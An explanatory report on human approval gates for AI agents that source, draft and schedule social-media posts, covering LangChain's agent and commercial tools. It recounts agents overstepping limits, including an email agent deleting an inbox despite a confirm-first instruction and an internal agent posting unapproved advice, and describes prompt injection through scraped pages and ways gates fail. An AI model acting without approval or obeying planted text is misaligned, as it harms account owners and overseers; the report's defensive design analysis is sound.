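# Human approval in AI agents that find, write and schedule social-media posts

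## How an automated posting pipeline works and where a person can stop it

A social-media posting agent is a program that runs a person's or an organisation's accounts with little human help. It searches the web for material, chooses what to share, then writes and schedules the post. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, makes the decisions and writes the text. Many of these programs have an approval gate, a point where the software cannot continue until a reviewer approves, edits or rejects what it proposes. The reviewer is a person or sometimes a group.

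A pipeline is the series of stages that turns raw material into a public post. Suppose, for example, that an aquarium gives an agent access to its X account and asks for three posts a week.

On Monday morning the agent gathers forty items from news sites, science feeds and the aquarium's events calendar (sourcing). For Wednesday's post it keeps an article about sleeping octopuses, because the calendar shows an octopus talk on Thursday at three (curating). It then writes: "Scientists have proved that octopuses dream. Come and meet ours on Thursday at 3" (drafting). The draft is wrong, because the article reported only that changing skin patterns might be a sign of dreaming. The agent sets the post to go out at six on Wednesday evening (scheduling). At six, software posts the text to X (publishing).

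"Proved" is a silent error, meaning that the output looks complete and plausible and nothing signals a mistake. Such errors can also affect later steps. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads later steps in a supply chain to order too much or too little. The aquarium's agent could similarly repeat the dreaming claim in Friday's post.

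### What separates an agent from a scheduling tool

With older scheduling software, a person writes the post and picks the account and time, and the program publishes it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, distinguishes workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in code beforehand, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. So the aquarium's agent may look for a second article, leave a slot empty, or add a LinkedIn version of the octopus post without anyone having specified that sequence in advance.

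A tool is a function that the model can call to do something outside itself. Some tools, such as web search, only read, while others write, meaning that they change something, as a tool that schedules posts changes a public account. Older scheduling services have become tools of this kind. Buffer, for example, now lets Claude, ChatGPT and other assistants create and schedule posts and manage the queue. Buffer's *How to Post on Social Media from Claude* shows the assistant editing posts already in the queue. This is convenient, but it means that a post a person read on Monday may have changed by the time it goes out on Wednesday.

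### Why publication is hard to undo

This matters more because a bad post can't simply be undone. IMDA lists sending communications among irreversible actions, along with permanently deleting data and making payments, and advises organisations to require human approval for such actions. It contrasts an agent that books meetings, which can easily rebook them after a mistake, with one that emails people outside the organisation.

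According to X's *How to delete a Post*, deleting a post removes it from the account, followers' timelines and X's search results, along with any plain reposts. Reposts with an added comment stay up, as does text that other people have pasted into their own posts. X cannot remove copies on other websites, and deletion does not affect screenshots people have saved. X's *Help with Google search visibility* adds that search engines may keep showing a deleted post from their stored copies for a while.

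Deletion also tends to come late. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, repeatedly collected view counts for thousands of posts on Twitter (now X) in January 2023. Views per second peaked, on average, 72 seconds after posting. In a second sample of about 5,000 posts, the median post took 79.5 minutes to reach half of its first day's views, and a quarter of posts took less than half an hour. The numbers are nearly four years old, so they give only a rough sense of scale. Still, if a marine biologist writes to the aquarium at eight on Wednesday evening to object to "proved", most of the people who will ever see the post have probably seen it by then.

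Removing what an agent has posted can depend on other people, as an incident outside social media shows. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its research agents had placed 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites without the company's knowledge (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error*). The links were not publicly listed, but OpenAI needed the hosting companies' help to remove the images and had not finished doing so when it made the announcement.

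### Where a gate can sit

A gate's position in the pipeline determines which failures a reviewer can see. The table lists six positions. "Off-brand" content may be accurate but does not fit the tone, values or views of the account's owner.

| Gate position | What the reviewer decides | Failures it can reach | Failures that arise after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting sources | Which sites, feeds and calendars the agent may read | Unreliable or hostile source | A bad article on a good site, irrelevant topic, false statement, off-brand tone, wrong account, bad timing |
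| Choosing topics | Which of the collected items deserve a post | Irrelevant topic; a doubtful source, if the list shows the links | False statement, off-brand tone, wrong account, bad timing |
| Approving the draft | Whether the text, image and link are fit to publish | False statement, off-brand tone, irrelevant topic | Changes to the text after approval, wrong account, bad timing |
| Approving the schedule | Which account, day, hour and time zone | Wrong account, bad timing that is already foreseeable | News that breaks between approval and publication |
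| Checking again just before publication | Whether the post still suits the day | Bad timing, cancelled events, facts that have gone stale | Technical faults in publishing, such as a post that reaches only one of two networks |
| Reviewing after publication | Whether to leave, correct or delete the post | Any visible failure, but only to limit the damage | Further spread of copies and screenshots |

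Approving sources takes the least work of these, because one decision covers every post drawn from a source. However, the reviewer approves a whole site rather than individual articles. This check is especially useful against prompt injection, which is text planted in a page in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction. For example, a page about octopuses could carry a hidden line telling any AI system to recommend a certain shop. A short list of trusted sources keeps most such pages away from the agent. Postoria's *How to build an AI social media agent with human review*, a guide from a company that sells scheduling software, adds that builders should treat outside content as data, never as instructions.

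"Human approval" usually means approval of the draft. A reviewer at that stage can in principle catch any earlier mistake, but in practice this depends on what the screen shows. The error in "Scientists have proved that octopuses dream", for example, is easy to miss unless the source article is shown beside it. Postoria's guide recommends showing the reviewer the final post, the exact destination, the requested time, the source facts and any warnings from automatic checks. This is a vendor's advice, not evidence that the approach works, but it is hard to see how a reviewer could spot a misreported study without seeing the study.

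The account and the posting time need to be approved separately from the text. If the agent can also post from the director's personal account, for example, a perfect text could still appear under the wrong name. Postoria also advises that the publishing step send only the exact version the reviewer approved, and that the system store a hash of that version, a short code computed from the content that changes if the content does. This prevents edits made in the queue after approval from being published unreviewed.

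Suppose the octopus dies on Wednesday morning. The source was sound, somebody had corrected "proved", the account was right, and six o'clock was a sensible time to post, so every approval was correct when the reviewer gave it. Only a check made after the death can stop a post that invites people to come and meet the animal, and a pipeline whose last approval came on Monday has no such check.

### What the reviewer can answer, and what happens when nobody does

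LangChain makes software that many developers use to build agents, and it publishes a social-media agent of its own. Its documentation, *Human-in-the-loop*, describes how an agent can be paused for human review. Each time the model proposes a tool call, the software checks the call against a policy the developer has written. If the policy requires review, the software raises an interrupt, which saves the agent's state and pauses the agent until the reviewer answers.

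A reviewer's three main options are to approve, edit or reject a post. Approving lets the call run exactly as proposed. Editing changes the call before it runs, for instance by replacing "have proved" with "suspect". Rejecting skips the call and sends the reason back to the agent, which can then try again. LangChain warns that large edits may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool more than once, which could publish a duplicate post. LangChain also offers "respond", for answering a question from the agent. It is unsuitable for refusing a post, because the software records the reply as a successful result and the agent would carry on as if the post had gone out.

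When no reviewer responds to a draft, the system either holds it or publishes it, depending on its default on silence. LangChain's software keeps an unanswered request pending and runs the tool once an answer comes. Holding a draft is the safe choice if it contains a false statement, but it is less safe if the draft includes a date, because a reviewer who clears the backlog on Friday could approve an invitation to a talk held on Thursday.

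A time limit keeps a post from waiting indefinitely for approval. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from an internet-infrastructure company, uses expense claims as its example. The program waits up to seven days for approval, after which the developer can have it either pass the request to a manager or reject it. Another version sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to the manager after twenty-four. IMDA recommends that systems deny an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. For the aquarium, a sensible limit would be Wednesday at six, after which the system would reject the post.

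The opposite default, where posts go out unless someone stops them, is easy to choose without noticing. Buffer assures its customers that an AI assistant will not post without permission because "you're always the last step", and explains that posts arrive in the queue "as drafts or scheduled posts". The customer has a chance to review both, but a draft is not published until the customer acts, while a scheduled post goes out at its set time even if nobody has opened the queue, unless something else holds it.

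### In the loop and on the loop

*Not all humans in the loop are equal*, from the marketing-technology newsletter chiefmartec, defines a human as "in the loop" when the agent pauses and waits for a decision, and "on the loop" when the agent keeps running while a person monitors it and can intervene. IMDA uses a finer scale. At one end, a person approves every action. At the next level, the agent asks for approval only at significant steps, and at the level after that, only at critical steps or after failures. At the far end, the agent needs no approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards.

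LangChain's co-founder, Chase (2024), argued in *UX for Agents, Part 2* that agents become far more useful when they work in the background, many at a time, and that people can trust them there if they can see every step. A user who finds a mistake at step four of ten should be able to pause the agent, return to step four, correct it and let the agent continue. This works well for sourcing, curating and drafting, because nothing has been published yet. It does not work for publishing, because returning to an earlier step cannot undo a post that has already gone out. A person who only watches has to notice the fault and act within minutes.

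AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, holds that sending every agent action to a human produces rubber-stamp approvals, and recommends pausing only where human judgement changes the outcome. The concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The size of the effect depends on reviewers' catch rate, the share of faulty drafts that they stop or correct. The problem is worst for an agency that clears hundreds of posts a day, while reviewing three posts a week will not wear anyone out. If an agent is to pause for only a few kinds of action, there is a strong case for making publishing one of them.

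### Gates that software enforces

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, even though she had told it to "Confirm before acting." The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can handle a user's email and calendar. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Yue's explanation, reported in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, was that the arrangement had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the agent's accumulated context, a process called compaction, and the instruction was lost.

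The case concerns email rather than posts, but it shows the difference between an approval gate and an instruction to check first. With a gate, code outside the model blocks the publishing function until a reviewer approves, whatever text the model produces. Yue's instruction was only text for the model to read, so it could be lost like any other text. IMDA likewise advises organisations using OpenClaw to enforce approval through system-level controls where possible, since the agent may bypass or "forget" safeguards that exist only in a prompt.

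Implexa's *Buffer MCP*, an instruction file for agents that use Buffer, tells the agent to confirm the account, channel, final text, time and time zone, and to change nothing without explicit approval of that exact action. This is an excellent checklist for a reviewer, but like Yue's instruction, the file cannot block a call.

An incident inside Meta comes closer to social posting. The Information reported in March 2026 that an engineer had asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question on an internal discussion forum, and that the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, and according to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, an employee who followed it exposed sensitive data to unauthorised staff for about two hours. Meta replied that "no user data was mishandled" and that further checks by the engineer who acted on the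 advice would have prevented the incident. With an enforced gate on the forum's posting function, the first engineer would have been shown the answer before anyone else could act on it, but might still have missed the mistake.

Enforcement also covers only the actions it is set up to cover. A developer using LangChain's software can set a tool to run without review, or write a condition that lets some calls through. The software checks that condition again when the agent resumes, and if the result has changed, the tool may run even though the reviewer rejected the call. Letting the agent control a web browser leaves a larger gap, because it can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing. Requiring approval for the aquarium's posting tool doesn't stop the agent from posting through a browser that is logged in to X. IMDA therefore advises organisations to test the restrictions by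 attempting forbidden actions before they deploy an agent.

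## LangChain's Social Media Agent, step by step

LangChain's *Social Media Agent* is an open-source program that turns a web link into draft posts for X and LinkedIn, waits for a person to accept or change them, and then schedules them. AI Agent Store's *LangChain Social Media Agent*, a directory entry from August 2026, describes it as a reference application, meaning working code that developers copy, adapt and run themselves. The code is free, but users may have to pay for the language model and other services it relies on. LangChain has used the program for its own posts, and its co-founder has explained why the company wants people involved in agents of this kind.

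The code's setup guide puts "agent" in quotation marks, with some reason. By Anthropic's distinction between agents and workflows, the program is closer to a workflow, because the developers set the main steps in advance and the model makes judgements and writes the text within them. This helps with approval because the model doesn't choose the next step, so it can't go straight from drafting to publishing.

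### From a Slack message to a draft

Suppose the aquarium adopts the program. A keeper finds the article about sleeping octopuses and pastes the link into a channel on Slack, the workplace chat service. Once a day, a scheduled job reads the channel and starts a separate run for each link. LangChain itself works this way, with one channel for links and another for the agent's updates. People therefore find most of the links, and every link has passed a weak first check because somebody thought it worth sharing.

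Other ways of giving the agent links weaken that check further. Arcade.dev, a company whose software can handle the agent's logins to X and LinkedIn, built a web page that sends the agent every link on a chosen page of Notion, a note-taking app. People save links for many reasons, so a saved link is poor evidence that anyone wanted to post it. Arcade.dev's web page can also merge several links into one post, so the reviewer has to check a few sentences against several articles.

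Once a run starts, the web-scraping service Firecrawl fetches the article's text. A model then checks whether the content is relevant by comparing it with the "business context", a prompt that describes the organisation and what it wants from its posts. LangChain's describes its products and services. The aquarium's might read: "We are a public aquarium. We share news about marine animals and conservation, and we promote our talks." The octopus article is about a marine animal, so it easily passes this check.

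Next, the model writes what LangChain calls a marketing report. Geeky Gadgets, a technology site whose account of the agent credits LangChain, says this organises the raw page into a form that makes the posts easier to write. The post is thus a summary of a summary, and small losses of caution at each stage can add up to a false claim. The article reports that changing skin patterns might be a sign of dreaming. The model might shorten this to "new evidence that octopuses dream" in the report, then write "Scientists have proved that octopuses dream" in the draft post.

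For X, the model must also fit the post into 280 characters. Words like "might" and "some researchers" are easy to cut because the sentence still reads well without them.

With the full setup, the agent also ranks candidate images and chooses one for the post. It stores images in a folder that LangChain tells users to make public so that the image addresses work. If the agent stores an image before the reviewer answers, anyone with the address can open it while the post is still waiting for approval. That hardly matters for a stock photo, but it could for a photo of an exhibit the aquarium hasn't announced.

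The run now pauses, and the draft appears in front of a reviewer for the first time.

### What the model decides before anyone looks

A reviewer can judge the wording and the picture because both are on the screen, but the relevance check is harder to supervise because a link that fails it never becomes a draft.

Imagine that a keeper pastes an article about the city's plan to change how it treats harbour water. The model discards the article because it doesn't mention animals. Nobody had written into the business context that the aquarium fills its tanks from the harbour, or that visitors have been asking about the plan for weeks.

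Suppose staff paste a hundred links a month and the model wrongly discards five. Even a reviewer who reads every draft carefully will catch none of the five, because they never become drafts, and the month's approval records won't show the mistakes. Wrongly keeping an irrelevant article does much less harm, since the reviewer can reject the draft in a few seconds. This is a good reason to tell the model to let doubtful links through, though each one gives the reviewer more to read.

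The person who pasted the link may notice that it never became a post. They probably will at a small aquarium, but it is much less likely at a company where dozens of people paste links, or where the links come from somebody's notes. A developer could address this by sending the discarded links, each with the model's reason, to the Slack channel that already receives updates. LangChain's setup guide doesn't describe such a list, but adding one wouldn't require changing the approval step.

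The agent uses the business context prompt in the relevance check, and again when it writes the marketing report and drafts the post. If the aquarium opens a jellyfish hall and nobody updates the prompt, the model may discard articles about jellyfish, and it may leave the hall out of posts where a mention would have been natural. A reviewer might notice a missing mention in a draft, but has no draft to check if the model discarded the article.

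### False and hostile pages

The relevance check tests whether a page suits the organisation, not whether it is true. An aquarium's check could pass an invented story about an octopus that predicts storms. LangChain's setup guide describes no separate fact-checking step, so the keeper who pasted the link and the reviewer have to catch any false claims. Each may assume the other has checked, because the keeper knows a reviewer will see the draft and the reviewer knows a colleague chose the article.

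A scraped page can also contain instructions to the model, which is the prompt injection described earlier. Someone might hide a line in the octopus article instructing any AI system to mention half-price aquarium tickets and link to a site that imitates the aquarium's. The developers fixed the order of the steps, so this text can't make the program skip the reviewer, but it can change what the reviewer sees. The marketing report makes the trick harder to spot, because a line that would look bizarre in the article may reach the reviewer as a cheerful, well-written sentence about tickets. To catch it, the reviewer would have to open the link or remember that the aquarium has no such offer.

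Other social-media tools have the same weakness. An automatic security scan published on skills.sh, a directory of instruction files for AI agents, flagged a file that has an agent analyse posts scraped from social platforms. According to the scan, the file has no explicit markers to separate these posts from the agent's instructions, but it is still safe overall. An attacker could use this gap, though the scan did not report an actual attack.

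### How the run pauses and resumes

LangChain built the pause on its general interrupt function, and LangChain's *Interrupts* explains how it works:

1. The program reaches a line that calls the function, and passes it a request for the reviewer.
2. The software saves the state of the run, which for the aquarium would include the link, the report and the draft. It files this state under a thread ID, a label that identifies the run.
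3. The software hands the request to whatever screen the reviewer uses, and the run waits for as long as it takes.
4. When the reviewer answers, the program starts again with the same thread ID, loads the saved state and receives the answer as the result of the function call.

With a new thread ID, the program would start an empty run without the draft. LangChain recommends keeping the saved state in a database for real use, because state held only in working memory is lost when the program stops.

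The request can contain almost any data that a program can write as text, so the developer chooses what the reviewer sees. A developer could send only the draft, or add the source facts, account and posting time that Postoria recommends showing.

After the reviewer answers, the software repeats the whole node (LangChain's term for one step of the program) from the beginning, rather than continuing from the line where it stopped. LangChain warns that anything the node did before the pause will happen again, so a node that creates a record and then asks for approval will create the record twice.

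The consequences can be worse if the same node also calls a language model. Suppose a developer adapting the agent puts the drafting and the pause in the same node. The reviewer approves "Octopuses may dream". The node then starts again, and the model writes a new draft, "Octopuses dream, scientists say". The program applies the stored approval to the new text, so the aquarium publishes a post that the reviewer didn't approve. The developer can prevent this by drafting in an earlier node, so that the text is already part of the saved state when the run pauses. LangChain's own example of reviewing a text works this way.

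Two other programming mistakes can make the approval gate fail. The software pauses a run by raising an exception, the signal programs use to report that something unusual has happened. Developers often write code that catches exceptions so that a small fault doesn't crash the program. If that code surrounds the interrupt, it also catches the pause signal, and the run continues without stopping. The second mistake can occur in nodes that ask several questions. The software matches answers to questions by their order, so if the program sometimes skips a question, it can attach an answer to the wrong one. For example, a yes to "Use this picture?" could count as a yes to "Publish now?" Nobody has reported these faults in the Social Media Agent, but anyone who changes its code could introduce them. A developer should test the altered version on a dummy account before connecting it to a real one.

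A program can also use the interrupt function to make a gate stricter, by checking a person's answer and asking again if it is invalid. LangChain's example is a form that rejects any age below one. The aquarium could use the same technique to reject a posting time that has already passed or that falls after the talk the post advertises.

### The Agent Inbox and three ways to involve a person

LangChain's thinking about when an agent should stop appears in Chase (2025), in *Introducing ambient agents*. An ambient agent, in Chase's sense, responds to events such as a new email instead of waiting for someone to open a chat, and it can handle several events at once. Chase describes three patterns for involving a person, all with examples from an email assistant:

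- **Notify:** the agent tells the person about something but takes no action. The assistant might flag a document that only Chase can sign.
- **Question:** the agent asks for information it lacks, such as whether Chase wants to attend a particular conference, instead of guessing.
- **Review:** the agent proposes an action, such as sending an email, and the person approves it, edits it or explains how to change it.

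The Social Media Agent uses review for its drafts. According to Geeky Gadgets, it also sends Slack notifications about whether it has scheduled a post and uploaded its media. The question pattern would suit the harbour article. Instead of discarding the link, the agent could ask a keeper, "Does this plan affect the aquarium?" and get a one-word answer. Too many questions would annoy keepers, so the agent would have to ask only about links it found hard to judge.

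One of Chase's three reasons for involving people is that it lowers the stakes. A company would have to trust an agent enormously to let it email an important client unsupervised, but it can release a less reliable agent if a person approves each message. This is true, but Chase goes too far in adding that "you can be sure that no errant email will get sent". The person may miss a mistake and approve the email anyway.

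Another reason is that people ask their colleagues questions and run ideas past them, so an agent that does the same will win trust and more people will use it. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that the agent's output improves. That trust could even make human approval less effective, because a reviewer who sees the agent as a dependable colleague may read its drafts less closely.

Chase also argues that agents need feedback to learn what their users want. According to Geeky Gadgets, the Social Media Agent has a feedback mechanism that learns a user's preferences over time. If the reviewer keeps changing "proved" to "suggests", later drafts may become more careful. The benefit depends on the quality of the reviewing, though, because a reviewer who approves overexcited posts may teach the agent to write more of them.

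LangChain first tried Slack for these exchanges. Everyone already used it, but notifications were easy to lose, a backlog soon built up, and it was awkward to do anything except type a reply. The company then built the Agent Inbox, a separate web page modelled on an email inbox and a customer-support system. It lists the runs waiting for a person and has room for buttons and panels. The aquarium's reviewer can use it to accept, edit or reject the draft, or to respond with feedback such as "Describe what the researchers saw, and mention Thursday's talk."

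At its release in January 2025, the inbox sorted items only by time and served one user. Chase planned to add sorting by priority and a way to assign items to different people. Without priority sorting, a draft about tonight's talk could sit in a long list among drafts that could wait a month. Without assignments, two reviewers sharing the work would need to agree in advance on who reads what, or each might leave a draft for the other.

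### Keeping posts on brand

LangChain tries to prevent off-brand content with prompts, and the reviewer deals with whatever gets past them. An organisation that adapts the agent rewrites four pieces of text: the business context, the structure instructions, the content rules and a set of finished posts for the model to imitate. The default structure is a header, a body and a call to action, while the content rules set the general style. LangChain considers the example posts one of the most important parts of the prompt. It suggests trying the agent without the structure instructions and relying on the examples and content rules instead.

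The code comes with example posts from popular accounts that focus on AI. If the aquarium forgot to replace them, its octopus news would probably read like a software announcement, which a reviewer would notice at once.

A post that sounds right but takes a position the organisation doesn't hold is harder to notice. Suppose a keeper pastes an article about overfishing. The structure instructions ask for a call to action, so the draft ends by urging readers to sign a petition for lower fishing quotas. The facts are correct and the tone is friendly, but the aquarium has never taken a side on quotas and is running a lobster-breeding project with the local fishing fleet. Nobody put this in a prompt because nobody expected it to come up. A curator who works on the project would delete the line, but a temporary assistant in his first week might approve it. The aquarium therefore needs a reviewer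 who knows the organisation, and it should add a rule about petitions once the problem has appeared.

A rule in a prompt, like Yue's instruction to her email agent, can't force the model to comply. In one set of posting instructions listed on Smithery, a directory of tools for AI agents, every post "MUST" have an image and is "NOT complete" without one. Ordinary code would enforce this kind of rule better. A few lines could check that the image file exists, count the characters and search for banned words, then send a faulty draft back before a reviewer sees it. These checks can't determine whether a petition fits the aquarium's position, but they leave the reviewer more time for such questions.

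### After the reviewer accepts

Once the reviewer accepts a draft, the agent schedules it. According to Geeky Gadgets, the user can set an exact date and time or assign a priority level from P1 to P3. LangChain's setup guide mentions no further check between acceptance and publication, which may be weeks apart. Arcade.dev, for example, recommends using the agent to process fifty links, schedule the posts over the following weeks and go on holiday.

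The account a post is published from depends on settings that the reviewer may never see. To post on LinkedIn as an organisation rather than as an individual, the user has to turn on a setting and supply the organisation's ID. A developer can also choose between the two when starting a run, and that choice overrides the general setting. So if the director connected her own LinkedIn profile and nobody turned on the organisation setting, the aquarium's post would appear under her name.

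### A later agent that stops at the draft

In August 2026, LangChain showed an agent that leaves publishing to people. According to The AI Wire's *Scheduled social research agent* (2026), a short summary of a video by a LangChain developer called Casper, the agent searches X and Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. It drafts three posts a day and delivers them to Slack at 9 a.m. Pacific time. It remembers earlier topics to avoid repeating them. The summary is second-hand, but LangChain's *Add schedules to Managed Deep Agents* confirms that a schedule can start an agent without a message from a user and that the agent's final answer can go to a chosen Slack channel.

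The newer agent gives the model more control over sourcing. In the older design, a keeper chose the octopus article and might ask what happened to it. In the newer one, the model searches two busy sites and picks material for three posts, so it passes over far more than any person will see. Nobody is expecting a particular link to appear.

By contrast, the model has no control over publishing, at least as The AI Wire describes the agent. The pipeline ends with a message in Slack, and a person who likes a draft has to post it. If the agent has no posting tool and no other access to the account, a hidden instruction on a web page can't make it publish anything. Ignoring a draft is also safe, because it scrolls out of view without being posted. LangChain had moved away from Slack because unanswered requests piled up there, but that matters much less when no run is waiting for an answer.

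A person posting by hand can paste a good draft into the wrong account or lose half a sentence while copying it. An organisation might therefore prefer to give the agent a posting tool and require human approval before the agent uses it. According to *Managed Deep Agents is now in Public Beta* (Moreira, 2026), the platform's agents can pause for human approval before sensitive actions.

The developer would then have to be careful about time zones, because LangChain's recurring schedules run on UTC unless the developer names another zone. An agent set to run at 9 a.m. would start at one or two in the morning in California. If it only delivers drafts to Slack, they will be waiting when people arrive at work. But if a recurring job publishes approved posts, the aquarium's invitation will go out while nearly all of its intended audience is asleep.

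## Commercial posting tools that make approval a setting

LangChain's agent comes with an approval step, which developers who adapt it would have to remove to avoid. Finished posting tools usually make approval a setting, which may be off, cost extra, or let some users skip it. Four products show how much these settings vary. Their help and product pages are good evidence of what the settings do, but not of how many bad posts reviewers stop.

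Birdeye's *Introducing the Social Publishing Agent* (2025) describes an agent for local businesses as "fully autonomous", with optional review. The agent writes up to seven posts a week, using a description of the business, a holiday calendar, and popular past posts from the business and its competitors. According to Birdeye's *How to set up and use the Social AI Publishing Agent*, the customer chooses whether these appear on the calendar as suggestions or as scheduled posts that publish automatically. Approval is a separate task that the customer can turn on or off. It is off in the guide's sample test run, where the agent writes six posts and picks times for them without review. Customers can also clone an agent to other branches, so a business that turned approval off at one branch could easily do the same at many others.

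Planable, which agencies use to review posts with their clients, has four approval modes. "None" removes approval, and "Optional" offers an approve button but lets people publish without it. "Required" blocks a post until one person approves it, and "Multi-level" requires two or more people to approve it in sequence. Planable's guide to building an agent with ChatGPT calls approval "mandatory by design", but also tells customers to buy the Pro plan if they want Required mode. Pro starts at $59 a month per workspace, while Basic starts at $39 and has only the None and Optional modes.

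In Hootsuite, an administrator decides which users need approval and who gives it, with up to three layers of approval. According to Hootsuite's *Reduce risk and create better content*, only the larger plans include this. Hootsuite's *Document External Approvals* (2026) describes a button labelled "Mark as Approved (Bypass)" for users with the right permission. The button is useful if, for example, a lawyer has already agreed by email. The software logs each use, so a manager can see later who skipped the review, but by then the post may be public.

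The fourth product, Sprout Social, requires approval only for some users. Its *Message Approval Workflows* explains that users with publishing permission may submit a post for approval but don't have to, whereas users with the "Needs Approval" permission must. An agent using the login of a director with publishing permission might therefore skip a review that an intern has to pass.

In the table, "unstated" marks a question that these companies' help and product pages leave open.

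| Question | Birdeye | Planable | Hootsuite | Sprout Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is approval on by default? | Unstated; the customer can switch it off | Starting mode unstated | Depends on permissions an administrator sets | Depends on the author's permissions |
| Who may approve? | Owners, admins and external users | Owners, administrators and approvers, unless an admin changes this | People an administrator names; any colleague with access to the account for a one-off check | For the last step, users with "Approve Others" or full publishing rights |
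| What if nobody responds? | Reminders; final outcome unstated | Required mode holds the post; Optional mode can publish it | Unstated | The software rejects the post |
| Does a later edit reopen review? | Unstated | The company's pages differ | Unstated | Unstated |
| Does each network's version need its own approval? | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated, though rules can differ by account | Unstated, though permissions differ by account |
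| What can a connected AI agent do? | Birdeye's own agent can schedule posts for automatic publication | Create drafts, and approve them if its user may | Draft and schedule | Third-party descriptions conflict |

### When nobody responds

Sprout Social has the clearest default for posts that nobody has approved by their scheduled time. The software rejects the post and notifies the author, who can edit and resubmit it.

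Birdeye can remind approvers 24, 12 and 6 hours before a post's scheduled publication, but its guide to the agent doesn't explain what happens if nobody has approved the post by then. Birdeye's *How to streamline the Social content approval process* states that posts go live only after approval, so the software presumably holds unapproved posts. The document doesn't specify whether Birdeye immediately publishes a post that is approved a day late.

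Planable's Required mode also holds unapproved posts. But if a customer turns it on when the workspace already contains unapproved scheduled posts, Planable displays the prompt "Auto-approve scheduled posts?" Answering yes marks them all as approved, including any that nobody has read.

Omnovo, a small company that runs marketing for local businesses, changes its default over time. According to Omnovo's *How to Approve Your First Post*, drafts at first wait until the customer acts. After 30 days on either of two plans, the software automatically switches to approving any draft the customer doesn't reject or edit within three days, and publishes it at its scheduled time. Making this change automatically is risky because a customer who learned in the first month that drafts are safe to ignore can publish one in the second month by ignoring it.

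### Why approval has to cover an exact version

Suppose the aquarium's curator approves "Octopuses may dream. Come and meet ours on Thursday at 3." The next morning the jellyfish feeding moves from Thursday to Friday, and a colleague asks ChatGPT to replace "Thursday" with "Friday" in every scheduled post. Planable recommends this kind of bulk edit for updating product names, links and hashtags. The edit corrects the jellyfish post but also changes the octopus post, so visitors come a day late. If the octopus post stays approved after the edit, the record shows that the curator approved a version she never saw.

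A post can also go wrong without any change to its text. A colleague might replace the octopus photo with one showing schoolchildren whose parents never agreed to its use. "Come and meet our octopus tomorrow" becomes false if someone moves the post to another day. The post can go to the wrong account, such as the director's personal account.

An approval should therefore apply to one exact combination of text, image, account and time, and lapse if any of them changes. The software can enforce this with the hash that Postoria recommends, if it computes the hash from all four.

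Planable offers a setting that locks approved posts, so nobody can change the text, images, links or time until someone withdraws the approval. Without the lock, people can edit an approved post, and the help centre doesn't mention a second review. But an article by Planable's marketing team says an edited post will need approval again "depending on your workflow". An agency can test this with a dummy post before making promises to a client.

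Sprout Social doesn't let an approver revoke an approval. It suggests editing or deleting the post in the calendar instead, so the text can still change after approval.

Other companies have stricter rules. Zoho's *Approvals* explains that any edit to an approved post sends it back to the approvers as a new post, and Agorapulse makes posts read-only once they have an approval workflow. Zoho's rule is annoying if someone only wants to fix a comma, but the curator would have seen the word "Friday" under it.

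Even a locked post may look different once published. Sprout Social warns that a network can display a different link preview from the one the reviewer saw. In *What is a social media MCP?*, on Hootsuite's blog, Rodrigue (2026) reports that customers of REI, an outdoor retailer, noticed an Instagram advert showing a bicycle with two sets of handlebars. REI said that a Meta AI tool had altered the photo without REI's approval. If a network's software changes an image after the scheduling tool has sent it, someone has to look at the published post to notice.

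A similar problem arises when a post goes to several networks, because the text may differ on each. The aquarium's LinkedIn post might say that changing skin patterns could be a sign of dreaming, while the shorter X version says only "Octopuses dream." A reviewer who opens only the LinkedIn version and approves the set has also approved the overstated claim on X. Haiilo's guide *Approving or rejecting posts* describes software for sharing company posts in which a post stays pending on each channel until someone approves or rejects it there. This takes more clicks but gives the reviewer a reason to open each version.

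### Permission to draft and permission to publish

Many of these products now accept instructions from outside assistants through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to operate other software. Planable uses it to let ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini work in a customer's account. Posts the assistant creates arrive as drafts, and the customer grants separate permissions to edit, publish and approve.

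Letting an assistant approve posts can defeat the purpose of draft-only posting. Planable says that approval "stays a human-controlled step", but it also lets an assistant approve any post that its user could approve. Suppose the aquarium's director connects ChatGPT and grants every permission. ChatGPT could write a draft with a date and then approve it on her behalf. If the workspace automatically schedules approved posts, this one would go out on that date without anyone having read it, even in Required mode. Planable's pages include no rule against an assistant approving its own drafts. The director can prevent this by withholding the approve permission, or by connecting the assistant through the account of a "Writer", a role that can't approve posts by default.

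Planable's help centre advises customers to treat the assistant's access like a developer-level API token, which lets a program operate an account, and to start with tasks that only read data. This is good advice, especially because the assistant can also change and delete content.

Hootsuite's connection lets an AI assistant draft and schedule posts. The company describes its workflows as built around human review, but it doesn't say that the software holds every post an assistant schedules. The assistant's permissions depend on the user's account, so presumably it can schedule without approval if its user can. API Evangelist, a catalogue of software interfaces, also lists a Hootsuite command for approving a waiting message, so the approval itself may come from a program.

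The automation company Gumloop describes a Sprout Social connection that creates draft posts. But *create_publishing_post*, in a connector by the developer jginorio, schedules posts unless the user asks for a draft. Neither description makes clear whether the posts go through Sprout Social's approval workflow.

An agent with no access to a social account avoids these problems. Optimizely's Social Post Generation agent can by default search the web, open pages and put finished posts on a canvas, but it has no publishing tool. As with LangChain's later agent, a person has to post the text.

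### Letting routine posts through

An agency with ten clients that each post five times a week has fifty drafts to review each week. At two minutes each, this takes a hundred minutes and leaves little time to open the source articles. If the software published the forty-five most routine posts without review, the reviewer could spend twenty minutes on each of the other five. She would also be less likely to tire and start approving everything. Where regulations require approval before publication, the agency may not be able to do this.

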